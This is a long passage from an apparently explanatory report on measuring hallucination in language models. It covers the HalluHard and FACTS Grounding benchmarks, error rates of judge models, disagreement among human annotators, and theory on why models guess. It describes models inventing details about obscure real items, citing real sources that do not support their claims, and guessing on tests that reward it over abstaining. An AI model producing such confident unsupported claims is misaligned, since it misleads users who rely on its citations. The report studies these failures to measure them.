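For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report reference failures and content failures separately. Search cut the share of claims with a nonexistent or wrong reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude, and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. But even with search, 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2-thinking's failed the content check.

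These content failures overlap with the reference failures, because a claim with a bad reference usually fails on content too. Subtracting the reference failure rate from the total hallucination rate gives the share of claims that have a correct reference to a real source, but one that doesn't support the claim.

| Research questions | Bad reference | Correct reference, unsupported claim | All hallucinated claims |
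|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |

Search gave GPT-5.2-thinking real papers to cite, but the model attached unsupported claims to correctly cited papers about as often as it did without search (middle column). When it searched and got the reference right, the source failed to support the claim about half the time. For Claude with search, the figure was about a quarter.

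Search also makes the remaining errors harder to notice. A reader who checks only that each reference is real and correct would catch about 37% of GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucinated claims when the model works without search, but only 12% when it uses search. To find the others, the reader would have to open the cited papers.

One cause is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the judge could open but the models couldn't open from the links their searches returned. A model that has seen only an abstract or a search result can easily cite the right paper and then guess at its details. Claude also cited far more encyclopedia-style pages than GPT-5.2, which more often cited research papers. Fan and colleagues think this likely explains the difference in content failures. If so, part of Claude's lead comes from choosing sources that are easier to read, and a user who wants the primary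 literature may not count that as an advantage.

This explanation is also fairly encouraging, since developers can give a model a tool that reads PDFs. Fan and colleagues expect that using more computation and reading the sources more faithfully would reduce this kind of error. They are less hopeful about obscure facts, because new ones keep appearing.

### Why errors increase in later turns

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. In coding they fell.

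Fan and colleagues suggest that the rise comes from models building on their own mistakes, because at each turn the model's input includes the whole conversation, errors and all. In the research conversations, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references in later turns, while Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256. Most of the models in this comparison repeated fewer than one in ten, which seems too few to explain a general rise.

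The follow-up questions may matter more. In the legal conversations, the simulated user is instructed to ask questions that are "specific and focused on legal precedents, cases, or principles". A conversation that starts with a general rule of evidence can soon reach a detail that few courts have discussed and that the model has less information about. In coding, a narrower question usually means a smaller job. Fan and colleagues observe that those conversations start with building a program and end with fixing one function, which leaves fewer chances to invent something. Narrower questions could therefore raise the error rate in legal conversations and lower it in coding ones, even if earlier mistakes had no effect.

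Zhao and colleagues' experiment with biographies also counts against the copying explanation, at least within one answer, since a planted false opening sentence did almost no harm to the rest of the text. Fan and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would be to correct the first answer, ask the same follow-ups, and see whether the rise disappears. Under either explanation, users have reason to check the third answer at least as carefully as the first.

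### More reasoning, mixed results

Many recent models can reason in writing before they answer, and users can often set how much effort the model puts into that reasoning. Fan and colleagues varied this setting on the legal questions, without letting the models search.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | Not tested |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
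| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

Turning reasoning on clearly helped GPT-5.2. Beyond that, the pattern is uneven, and the bump at medium effort may be partly chance because all the claims come from 100 conversations. More effort barely changed Claude's results. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one across the whole benchmark (76.8% against 75.8%).

Fan and colleagues' explanation is that models that reason more write longer, more detailed answers, which gives them more chances to be wrong. GPT-5.2 cited 647 different sources with reasoning off and 920 at the highest setting. But the hallucination rate is a share of claims. Extra claims add to the number of errors, but they raise the rate only if they are more likely to be wrong than the other claims. They may well be if they are mostly dates, page numbers and fine distinctions, but the source counts don't show whether they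 are.

On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 at high effort without search had a lower rate than either model at its default setting with search. For questions like these, a firm choosing between a search tool and a higher reasoning setting might reasonably try the reasoning setting first. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, had no real effect. Claude averaged 60.0% at a temperature of 0 and 59.6% at 1.

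### Obscure subjects and invented ones

Fan and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 350 short questions that casts doubt on how much we can learn from a popular test, asking a chatbot about something that doesn't exist. Some questions were about made-up things, such as the elevation of Mount Everbriar. Others were about real but little-known things, such as a painter's work from a local gallery, or a paper with six citations on people who donate plasma after recovering from COVID-19. For art and research, the questions about real and made-up items used the same templates, so the wording can't explain the difference in results.

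Models tended to decline the questions about invented works but make up answers about the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues think the models do this because invented titles have no consistent trace in the training data, while obscure titles have a few traces. HalluHard's website calls the obscure case a "dangerous middle zone", in which the model has enough information to attempt an answer and fills in the missing details with likely ones.

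A lawyer who asks a model about a fictitious case and gets a refusal learns little about how the model will respond when asked about a real but minor case, and may come away with false confidence.

The coding results fit the same pattern. Without search, GPT-5 failed 28.7% of the time in Python and 62.0% in Elixir, a much less widely used language. Claude Opus 4.5 had a much smaller gap, with 20.0% in Python and 23.3% in Elixir, so the effect of a language's obscurity varies a lot between models.

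Reasoning affected models differently here as well. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 declined significantly more questions, especially about obscure items, while DeepSeek's models tended to decline fewer. All the models declined far less often in the long conversations than on these short questions. That lower rate is a concern for long answers, where a model can decline to give one detail and still write the rest.

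### Why LongFact rates are near 1%

Fan and colleagues report that models in the GPT-5 family had a hallucination rate of around 1% without web search on LongFact, the set of prompts for long answers described earlier. GPT-5's rate on HalluHard without search was 71.8%, so either figure alone would be a very poor guide to the other.

The usual explanation is that LongFact's prompts mostly concern subjects that many web pages cover. Those facts appear often in training data, so a model recalls them well, and a checker that searches the web will easily find a page that confirms them. Both advantages shrink for obscure subjects. Fan and colleagues cite *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), which found higher hallucination rates for subjects that have no Wikipedia page.

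Obscurity can't fully explain the failures, though. Half of HalluHard's research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations, and GPT-5 failed on 91.1% of its research claims. If half of those claims came from conversations about the highly cited papers, about 82% of them must have failed, even if every claim about the other papers failed too. GPT-5 surely doesn't get four in five facts wrong about such widely cited research, so some of these failures are probably not factual errors.

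Unlike LongFact, HalluHard requires the model to name a source that contains its claim, with correct details. One HalluHard question is about how survival analysis, a set of statistical methods often used in medical trials, handles patients who leave a trial early. Suppose the model writes that such patients still provide information up to the day they leave. A LongFact checker will pass this true statement as soon as it finds any page that agrees. For HalluHard, a model without search has to supply the source from memory. If it cites the wrong paper, the claim is hallucinated by HalluHard's definition even though it is true.

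LongFact mostly measures whether a model gets well-known facts right. HalluHard without search largely measures whether a model can recall the exact sources of facts, a rarer skill that most people also lack. HalluHard's scores with search are more relevant to professionals, because a lawyer who needs citations is unlikely to ask a model to produce them from memory.

### Citations in long research reports

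Several companies now sell deep research agents, which search the web at length and write a report with citations. Researchers have built separate tests for these products.

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du et al., 2025) sets 100 doctoral-level tasks. A judge model splits each report into statements, pairs each statement with the web address it cites, and removes duplicates. The benchmark then retrieves the page's text, and the judge decides whether that text supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of pairs that pass. The benchmark also reports the average number of supported citations per task, because a report with only three safe citations could have perfect accuracy.

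Citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). A report with 50 cited statements would have about 11 unsupported ones at 78% accuracy and 3 at 94%. If errors were independent, only about one such report in 22 would have no unsupported statements, even at 94%.

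Claude's 94% on DeepResearch Bench looks far better than the roughly 70% of claims that passed HalluHard's checks, even though the Claude model in that 2025 test was very likely older than Opus 4.5. HalluHard's obscure questions and follow-ups probably explain part of the gap. Its rules are also stricter, rejecting a citation for one wrong detail. DeepResearch Bench checks citations to web pages, which an agent can usually read in full, while many of HalluHard's research claims depend on papers that the model couldn't open.

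A newer test, DRACO, is closer to ordinary use because its 100 tasks, across ten subjects, come from what people asked Perplexity, an AI search company. The systems did worst on citation quality and factual accuracy, where the best one scored 65% and 68%, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. These scores come from marking schemes that include penalties, which are heaviest in medicine and law, so 65% for citation quality doesn't mean that 35% of the citations were bad.

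The same paper points out that tests of research agents checked whether a source backed a claim but not whether its web address existed. A month later, *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models on whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether the facts matched. Models did worst at matching the facts, and they also differed most on that check. HalluHard's results with search similarly show that models now find a real page on the subject more easily than they get its facts right.

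Citation accuracy also ignores claims that have no citation. *ResearcherBench* (2025), which tests research agents on questions at the frontier of AI research, therefore measures both the share of cited claims that their sources support and the share of all factual claims that have a citation. Suppose a report makes 100 claims and cites sources for 50, and the sources support 45 of those. Its citation accuracy is 90%, but a reader can trace only 45 of its 100 claims to a source that supports them. A company that reports only citation accuracy could raise its figure by deleting the citations it is least sure of. HalluHard has the same weakness because it leaves out uncited claims.

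None of these measures assesses whether the source is reliable. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey published in August 2026, found no benchmark that follows the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source. A report that cites and accurately quotes a manufacturer's press release on the benefits of a drug could get full marks for citation accuracy.

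## How accurate the automated judges are

Nearly every score so far depends on a judge model, and judges make mistakes. Under version 2 of FACTS Grounding, 31% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers failed. Anyone deciding whether to let the model summarise contracts needs to know how many of those failures were judging errors. Google has published enough about its judges for a rough estimate.

### Error rates of the FACTS judges

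To choose the judges for version 2, Cheng and colleagues compared candidate models' verdicts with human labels on 320 answers. They report each candidate's accuracy, precision (the share of answers it passed that were grounded) and recall (the share of grounded answers that it passed). These percentages fit a set of 252 grounded and 68 ungrounded answers, and the error rates follow from those counts.

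| Judge | Grounded answers passed | False alarm rate | Ungrounded answers passed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 183 of 252 (72.6%) | 27.4% | 22 of 68 | 32.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 of 252 (83.3%) | 16.7% | 35 of 68 | 51.5% |

As judges, GPT-5 failed more than a quarter of the grounded answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed about half of the ungrounded ones. A judge that passed every answer would have agreed with the human labels 79% of the time, more often than either model, but it would never have caught an ungrounded answer. Cheng and colleagues therefore ranked the candidate judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on grounded and ungrounded answers.

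The two winners scored 65.3 and 65.2 out of 100 on this measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, using version 1's instructions, scored 64.9, which is effectively a tie given a sample of 320 answers. But it passed 87% of the answers, while GPT-5 passed 64%. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro would have raised the panel's scores for the same answers by about 11 points.

The wording of the instructions matters as much as the choice of model. With version 1's instructions, GPT-5 passed 93% of the grounded answers and 72% of the ungrounded ones. With version 2's slightly modified instructions, it passed 73% of the grounded answers and 32% of the ungrounded ones.

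Jacovi and colleagues had seen similar swings when they tried seven sets of instructions on each of the version 1 judges. GPT-4o missed 98% of ungrounded answers with one set and only 18% with another, but the second set also produced false alarms on 39% of grounded answers. The set they chose for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro tells the judge to be "very strict" and to count a sentence as unsupported unless the evidence is "straightforward, indisputable", so some of the false alarms result from deliberate caution.

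### The highest attainable score

Flawless answers would not score 100% with the version 2 judges. GPT-5 would pass about 73% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 83%, for an average of 78%. A model whose answers were all ungrounded would still score about 42%, because the judges miss so many errors. For a model in between,

expected score = 0.42 + 0.36 × (true share of grounded answers).

Cheng and colleagues don't make this calculation, but the method is well established. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for any test that uses a judge model, and traces it to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 correction for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test.

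Gemini 3 Pro's score of 69.0% implies that about 75% of its answers were grounded, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% implies about 90%, and the 76.2% that Doroshenko reports for GPT-5.2 implies about 95%. Even if the formula is right, these estimates are uncertain by roughly 12 points either way, because the judges' error rates come from only 320 labelled answers.

Lee and colleagues also show that an imperfect judge scores weak models too high and strong models too low. With the version 2 judges, the change from too high to too low comes at about 66% grounded answers. These judges also compress the full range from 0% to 100% grounded answers into 36 points of score, so a one-point difference in score represents a difference of nearly three percentage points in grounded answers. If the formula holds, Gemini 2.5 Pro's five-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro corresponds to a real lead of about 14 points.

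In version 1, the three judges wrongly marked 5% to 17% of grounded answers as ungrounded, so even a model whose answers were all grounded would score only about 89%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.8%, about a point below that limit, so version 1 could hardly have measured any further improvement.

This casts doubt on the earlier finding that grounding improved slowly between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, since false alarms may account for most of the remaining failures. After correction with version 1's error rates, the share of ungrounded answers would have fallen from about 20% to about 2%, a larger proportional drop than on the mathematics competition.

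Version 1 also has some evidence that the correction works. Its three judges scored the same answers from nine models, and for a typical model the most lenient judge's score was about 16 points above the harshest judge's. Correcting each judge's scores for its own error rates reduced the gap to 8 to 9 points, so about half the disagreement seems to come from differences in how strict the judges are overall.

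### Where the calculation breaks down

OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% under version 2, below the 42% that the formula gives for a model with no grounded answers. Solving for o3's grounded share gives an impossible −16%.

Chance could explain part of this. The 42% comes from only 68 ungrounded answers and could easily be ten points too high. But correcting for that would raise o3's grounded share to only about 9%, which is hardly more believable, and o4-mini's 29.3% would still be too low.

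The formula also ignores the eligibility check, which lowered no model's score by more than three points in version 1. The check appears to be weak. On 450 answers with human labels, individual judges seem to have missed between 63% and 81% of the ineligible ones. Version 2 may disqualify more answers, but even if every answer were ungrounded, it would have to disqualify about one in seven to bring o3's score from 42% to 36%.

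The most likely explanation is that the judges' error rates differ between models. For the five models scored under both versions, the two sets of error rates give two estimates of the grounded share.

| Model | Implied grounded share, version 1 | Implied grounded share, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 78% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 78% | 39% |
| o3 | 57% | −16% |
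| o4-mini | 40% | −35% |

The two columns are fairly close for Gemini 2.5 Pro and far apart for the models lower down. If the error rates were constant, the columns would roughly agree for every model.

Error rates also vary between sets of answers. When Jacovi and colleagues validated the three version 1 judges, the judges missed an average of 45% of the ungrounded answers. The same judges missed 76% of the ungrounded answers in the set of 320 that Cheng and colleagues used, perhaps because the errors in those answers were subtler.

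*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when researchers measure a judge's error rates once and apply them to several models. It summarises a judge's quality as J, the share of good answers the judge passes plus the share of bad answers it catches, minus one. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. Correcting a model's score for the judge's errors involves dividing by J, so a low J magnifies any mismatch between the measured error rates and the judge's actual error rates on that model. J is 0.40 for GPT-5 as a FACTS judge and 0.32 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the mismatch is magnified about threefold.

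Fiedler tested this on exam questions answered by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On the biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. In one comparison, correcting for judge error with the same error rates for both models ranked the worse model higher, with high confidence. Fiedler advises having people label some answers from each model and checking that J is similar before applying shared error rates. Neither FACTS paper reports separate error rates for each model, so nobody can apply this check to the leaderboard.

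Error rates might differ partly because of answer length. An answer twice as long gives the judge twice as many chances to raise a false alarm. If false alarms occur independently for each claim, GPT-5 would pass only 53% of flawless answers that are twice as long as those in the validation set (0.726 × 0.726), and Gemini 2.5 Flash would pass 69%. The highest score a model could attain at that length would be about 61%, not 78%. o3's answers would have to be more than four times as long for this to explain its whole score, so length is probably not the only cause. Loose paraphrase or an unusual format might have a similar effect.

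The estimates for the leading models are uncertain for the same reason. If judges wrongly fail o3's grounded answers more often than average, they may wrongly fail Gemini 2.5 Pro's less often. If they wrongly failed 12% of Gemini's grounded answers instead of 22%, its score of 74.2% would imply that 70% of its answers are grounded, not 90%.

So judge error may well account for much of the gap between the leading models' scores and 100%, but the published data don't show that these models are nearly perfect. Settling the question would require human labels on a few hundred of a leading model's own answers.

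### Judges that score their own answers

The version 1 judges favored their own answers by 3.23 points on average, but inconsistently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked its own answers first among the nine models on the public prompts but fourth on the private ones. GPT-4o ranked its own answers fifth on the public prompts, which was also its overall rank.

Averaging scores from several judges dilutes self-preference. On a panel of two, a judge that favours its own answers by 3.23 points gains only about 1.6 points in the final score. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two judges in version 2, scored 69.6% and 69.9%. Without that advantage they would probably fall just behind Gemini 3 Pro's 69.0%, although the differences would still be within the margin of error. Self-preference is therefore a minor problem here compared with the false alarms and misses.

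### Judging long answers

Judges have more trouble with long answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, asked ten models to rate how well answers were grounded in retrieved passages, and compared the ratings with those of human experts. They examined three judges by answer length, and all three agreed less with the experts as the answers got longer.

They attribute this to the kind of errors in long answers. The short answers in their data were mostly either fully grounded or severely ungrounded, which are easy to tell apart. More of the long answers were moderately ungrounded, and weaker judges such as Gemini 2.0 Flash often rated these as fully grounded. Response-level benchmarks rely on judges to catch such cases, like a contract summary with one invented clause among 20 correct ones.

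Adding judges helps only if their scores are weighted well. Li and colleagues measured agreement with the experts by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. On groundedness, the best single judge reached 0.63, while a plain average of all ten judges reached only 0.58. A system that used only the judges it predicted would be reliable for each answer reached 0.68. FACTS uses a plain average, so a third judge might not improve it.

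*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced LongJudgeBench, which tests judges on much longer texts, averaging over 9,000 tokens. It compares the judges' verdicts with those of experts on research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing and medical reviews. The best combination of model and instructions agreed with the experts 67.4% of the time. The average over 32 combinations was 56.4%, while guessing would give about 50%.

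These figures mostly measure judgments of quality, so they shouldn't be read as error rates for grounding. In the task closest to a grounding check, the judge decides whether a long piece of reasoning reaches the correct answer. Its accuracy rose from 55% to 82% when it had a reference answer. A FACTS judge also has a reference, the source document, but finding the relevant sentence in it is harder than comparing two final answers.

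Some of the failures in LongJudgeBench could easily occur in a grounding test. In one case, a user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, which Anthropic had recently released. The response, about 14,000 tokens long, mostly described a different Anthropic feature that also streams data. The judge treated the two as the same and gave the response 8.85, while the human score was 5.37. In a grounding test, a judge with this weakness would pass a claim about one thing because the source supports a similar claim about another.

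The judges' accuracy generally fell as texts got longer for scientific surveys and for checking answers, but not for creative writing or medical reviews.

### How well people agree on grounding

All these error rates are measured against human labels, which are assumed to be correct. Fan and colleagues tested this assumption for HalluHard by comparing their two postgraduates' labels with each other and with several judges' verdicts.

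| Comparison | Does the source exist as cited? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The two people with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the people's consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| GPT model with web search, with the consensus | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE, with the consensus | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge comes close to human agreement and beats SAFE, but disagreement on 12% of claims is still large compared with the hallucination rates the judge is used to measure. With search, Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on the research questions was 29.6%. If the judge were wrong on 12% of those claims, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17%, if every mistake were a false alarm, to about 42%, if every mistake were a miss. The true rate is probably well inside that range, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel.

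Other groups have found people less reliable. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), 18 annotators labelled sentences against long source texts. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time. When two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time, so the researchers collected several votes on each answer.

Human experts also misjudge many claims. In *DeepFact* (2026), specialists with PhD-level knowledge checked claims in research reports on questions they had proposed themselves, in fields where they had published. The researchers hid some claims with known answers among the rest and made full payment depend on them. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. The claims were chosen for being important and risky, so this figure doesn't measure the specialists' accuracy on ordinary statements. But high-stakes users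 most need this kind of claim checked, and one expert with limited time is evidently not enough to do it reliably.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Researchers rechecking older datasets have found many wrong labels. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, took 160 examples from each of four datasets that test whether a text is consistent with its source. They had several language models label the examples again, and two of the researchers reviewed every case where the models disagreed with the original label. Between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. For example, one source called Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the original label for "She is the nominee in 2016" was "inconsistent".

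Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, did a similar check of 1,749 statements from 14 datasets and found 6.7% of the labels wrong and another 9.1% ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, the source supported the statement only if the reader knew that the "Red Devils" and "United" are both names for Manchester United. Careful annotators can disagree about such a statement, since a strict one may reject it while a football fan will accept it.

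After the researchers corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck, a small model built to check facts, fell from second to fifth among nine checkers. Bad labels can therefore lead a benchmark's designers to choose the wrong judge, especially when the candidates' scores are as close as they were for FACTS.

Most of the labels that Seo and colleagues corrected changed from unsupported to supported. This suggests that human annotators are sometimes too harsh, and that judges are sometimes right when they appear to miss an unsupported statement. But both studies checked only labels that a model disagreed with, so they could not find errors that people and models had both overlooked. Those errors are likely to be unsupported statements that sound plausible.

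### Whether the stricter judges are right

*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) provides evidence that people overlook such errors. It compares the original labels in RAGTruth, a widely used dataset of answers written from supplied texts, with a more carefully made set. In the new set, 676 answers originally labelled clean have at least one passage marked as unsupported.

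Of the newly marked passages, 39% were generalisations that the source didn't support, 25% had errors in numbers or logic, and 18% stated an inference as fact. In a legal example, the source said only that a fraternity would need to establish damages. The answer said the fraternity "cannot demonstrate actual financial harm", which could change a reader's view of whether to sue.

If the people who labelled the FACTS answers overlooked errors like this, some of the judges' apparent false alarms were correct. GPT-5 rejected 69 of the answers that people had labelled as grounded. Its real false alarm rate would be as low as 10% only if people had missed an unsupported statement in 49 of those 69 answers, or 19% of all the answers they labelled as grounded. That share is high, but possible if individual annotators are right only 77% of the time. If people did miss that many, the leading models'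 scores would also be closer to the truth than the corrected estimates are.

Even if the human labels are right, the version 2 judges are better at telling grounded answers from ungrounded ones. On the same 320 answers, they caught an average of 58% of the ungrounded ones, while the version 1 judges caught 24%. This suggests that many of the extra failures in version 2 are real errors that the version 1 judges missed.

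Better judges don't necessarily produce a more accurate overall score, though. By the human labels, 79% of the 320 answers were grounded. The version 1 judges would have reported 86%, which is 7 points too high, and the version 2 judges would have reported 70%, which is 9 points too low. Neither version's raw score is a reliable estimate of how often a model fails.

Human-labelled examples of similar answers can make a judge more accurate. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) presents FaithJudge, which gives the judge other summaries of the same article, along with the errors that people marked in them. The annotations also record whether each error is benign, unwanted or questionable, a distinction that FACTS doesn't make. With these examples, the judge agreed with people substantially better than existing detection methods did. The technique needs human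 annotations for each article, so it suits a benchmark with a fixed set of documents better than a law firm that receives new contracts every day.

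## Why models still make unsupported statements: theory and experiments

Judging errors can't explain every failure on these benchmarks, because people also find unsupported statements when they read the answers. The best-known explanation of why models make things up comes from theoretical work by Adam Kalai and others. It is mainly about answers from memory and explains much less about answers from a supplied document.

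### Why prediction produces errors on rare facts

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, asked how often such a model should state falsehoods even if its training text contained none. (They call a plausible falsehood a hallucination, with or without a source.)

The explanation depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because, if its probabilities don't match real frequencies, a simple adjustment would make it predict text better.

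Suppose the training text contains 1,000 posts about what somebody had for lunch, and 500 of those lunches appear only once. By a rule that goes back to Alan Turing, about half of all further posts will describe lunches that the training text doesn't contain. A calibrated model therefore has to give about half its probability to lunches it has never seen. It can't tell the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are vastly more numerous, so about half of the lunches it describes will be false. In general,

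hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts that appear exactly once) − (miscalibration) − (small terms).

The small terms shrink as the training data grows and as false alternatives outnumber true facts.

This bound gives no reason to expect errors on facts that appear many times, or on facts that follow rules, such as arithmetic. Kalai and Vempala note that the title of a book or article usually appears in many places, so rarity doesn't explain why models invent references. HalluHard shows that models without search often invent them. One possible cause is that a network can't store millions of titles exactly.

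Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to cover prompts and answers of "I don't know". They compare writing statements with the easier task of sorting them into valid and invalid, when half are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can do the sorting if it accepts the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. They prove that

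(error rate when writing) ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration. A stranger's birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, and no pattern to learn. Sorting such dates is little better than tossing a coin, which is wrong half the time, so the lower bound on writing errors is close to 100%. Across all birthdays, if 20% of those in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% wrong.

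These theorems describe models straight out of pretraining. Developers then train the models further, partly on human feedback, which reduces errors but makes the models less calibrated. The bound therefore doesn't set a minimum error rate for finished products.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues have a separate argument for why errors survive the later training, which is that most tests reward guessing. Suppose a model has a probability *q* of being right. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess is worth *q* on average and "I don't know" is worth zero, so even a wild guess is worth making. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, the expected score for guessing is

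*q* − *L*(1 − *q*),

which is above zero only when *q* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(Expected score for guessing. Abstaining always scores zero.)

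If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and "I don't know" scores 0, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined had no penalty for wrong answers and gave no credit for "I don't know".

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), a later version of the argument, includes an experiment in which four models each answered 4,326 short factual questions twice and withheld an answer if their two attempts disagreed. All four made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. A developer who chose methods by accuracy would reject this method. When the prompt stated how errors and abstentions would be scored, a similar check raised every model's score at every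 penalty, including zero.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the scoring rule. They would have scored higher by never answering, which complicates the incentive argument. Either the instruction was not enough to stop them from guessing, or their estimates of their own accuracy were poor. Changing the incentive during training may work better. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports fewer wrong answers from models trained with a reward for saying "I don't know".

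The arithmetic is certain and the benchmarks do reward guessing, but it is only a plausible conjecture that this is the main reason today's models guess.

### What changes when the source is in the prompt

If the model has the document, it doesn't matter how often a fact appeared in the training data. A tenant's notice period may appear nowhere on the web, but it is in the lease. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that there is no clear statistical argument that a model must make errors about a source it has been given, because anyone who can check answers against the source can also discard those that fail.

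The 2025 theorem covers prompts, so formally it applies here too. But its lower bound is large only if supported statements are hard to tell from unsupported ones, and having the source should make that much easier, though it's unclear by how much. The judges in version 2 of FACTS Grounding had the source and still missed between a third and a half of the ungrounded answers. Those judges work differently from the sorter in the theorem, but their misses suggest that the task isn't trivial.

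*Innovation* (2026) describes another limit of Kalai and Vempala's framework, which it builds on. The framework has no prompts, and a statement counts as true if it belongs to the collection of documents that the training data came from. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, so even a perfect summary of a new lease counts as a hallucination.

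The grading argument applies only partly to grounded answers. FACTS Grounding fails an answer for one unsupported claim, so once an answer is good enough to be eligible, adding claims can only hurt its score, which rewards leaving things out. But if a test checks only whether the final answer is correct, and the document doesn't settle the question, guessing still has a better expected score than declining. Kalai and colleagues make this point about search, which they say is no panacea. It is consistent with GaRAGe, where models seldom declined to answer even when none of the passages was relevant.

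### Failures under nearly ideal conditions

Models may make unsupported statements because real documents are long, badly organised or ambiguous. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) removed most of those difficulties by replacing the document with a list of short, self-contained statements that had no duplicates or contradictions. Models had to write a biography, a summary or an explanation based only on the list. Six of the eight tasks required the answer to include every statement and nothing else, while the other two let the model choose which statements to use.

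GPT-4o did best of the existing models. Its answers were perfect 27.9% of the time when it had to use all the material it was given, and 67.7% of the time when it could choose what to use. The finding by He et al. that leading models hallucinate in over 70% of outputs comes from the six tasks in which omissions also count as failures. The two tasks that allow omissions are a better measure of grounding, and in those about a third of GPT-4o's answers added something unsupported.

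Even a third may be too high, because the checker is supposed to pass a claim only if it means the same as one of the supplied statements, so it could reject a correct inference from two of them. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so current rates are probably lower. Still, GPT-4o was given a list of everything it was allowed to write and often wrote claims that weren't on it.

Training can change this behaviour a good deal. He and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of answers that kept to the list. When the model could choose which statements to use, the share of its claims that the list supported rose from 73.6% to 93.3%, slightly above GPT-4o's 90.2%, so a model evidently doesn't have to be large to get most claims right. However, only 52.9% of the small model's answers were perfect, compared with 67.7% of GPT-4o's, because its remaining errors were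 spread over more answers.

### When memory competes with the document

Some of those additions presumably come from what the model learned in training. To test this, He et al. had models write biographies of famous people from lists of statements, then replaced each person's name with another famous person's in both the request and the list. In one prompt, the model had to write a biography of Oscar Wilde as the scientist who discovered quantum mechanics. The swap leaves the task the same but makes the list contradict what the model learned.

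| Model | Real biographies | Swapped biographies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 23.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.1 | 1.0 |

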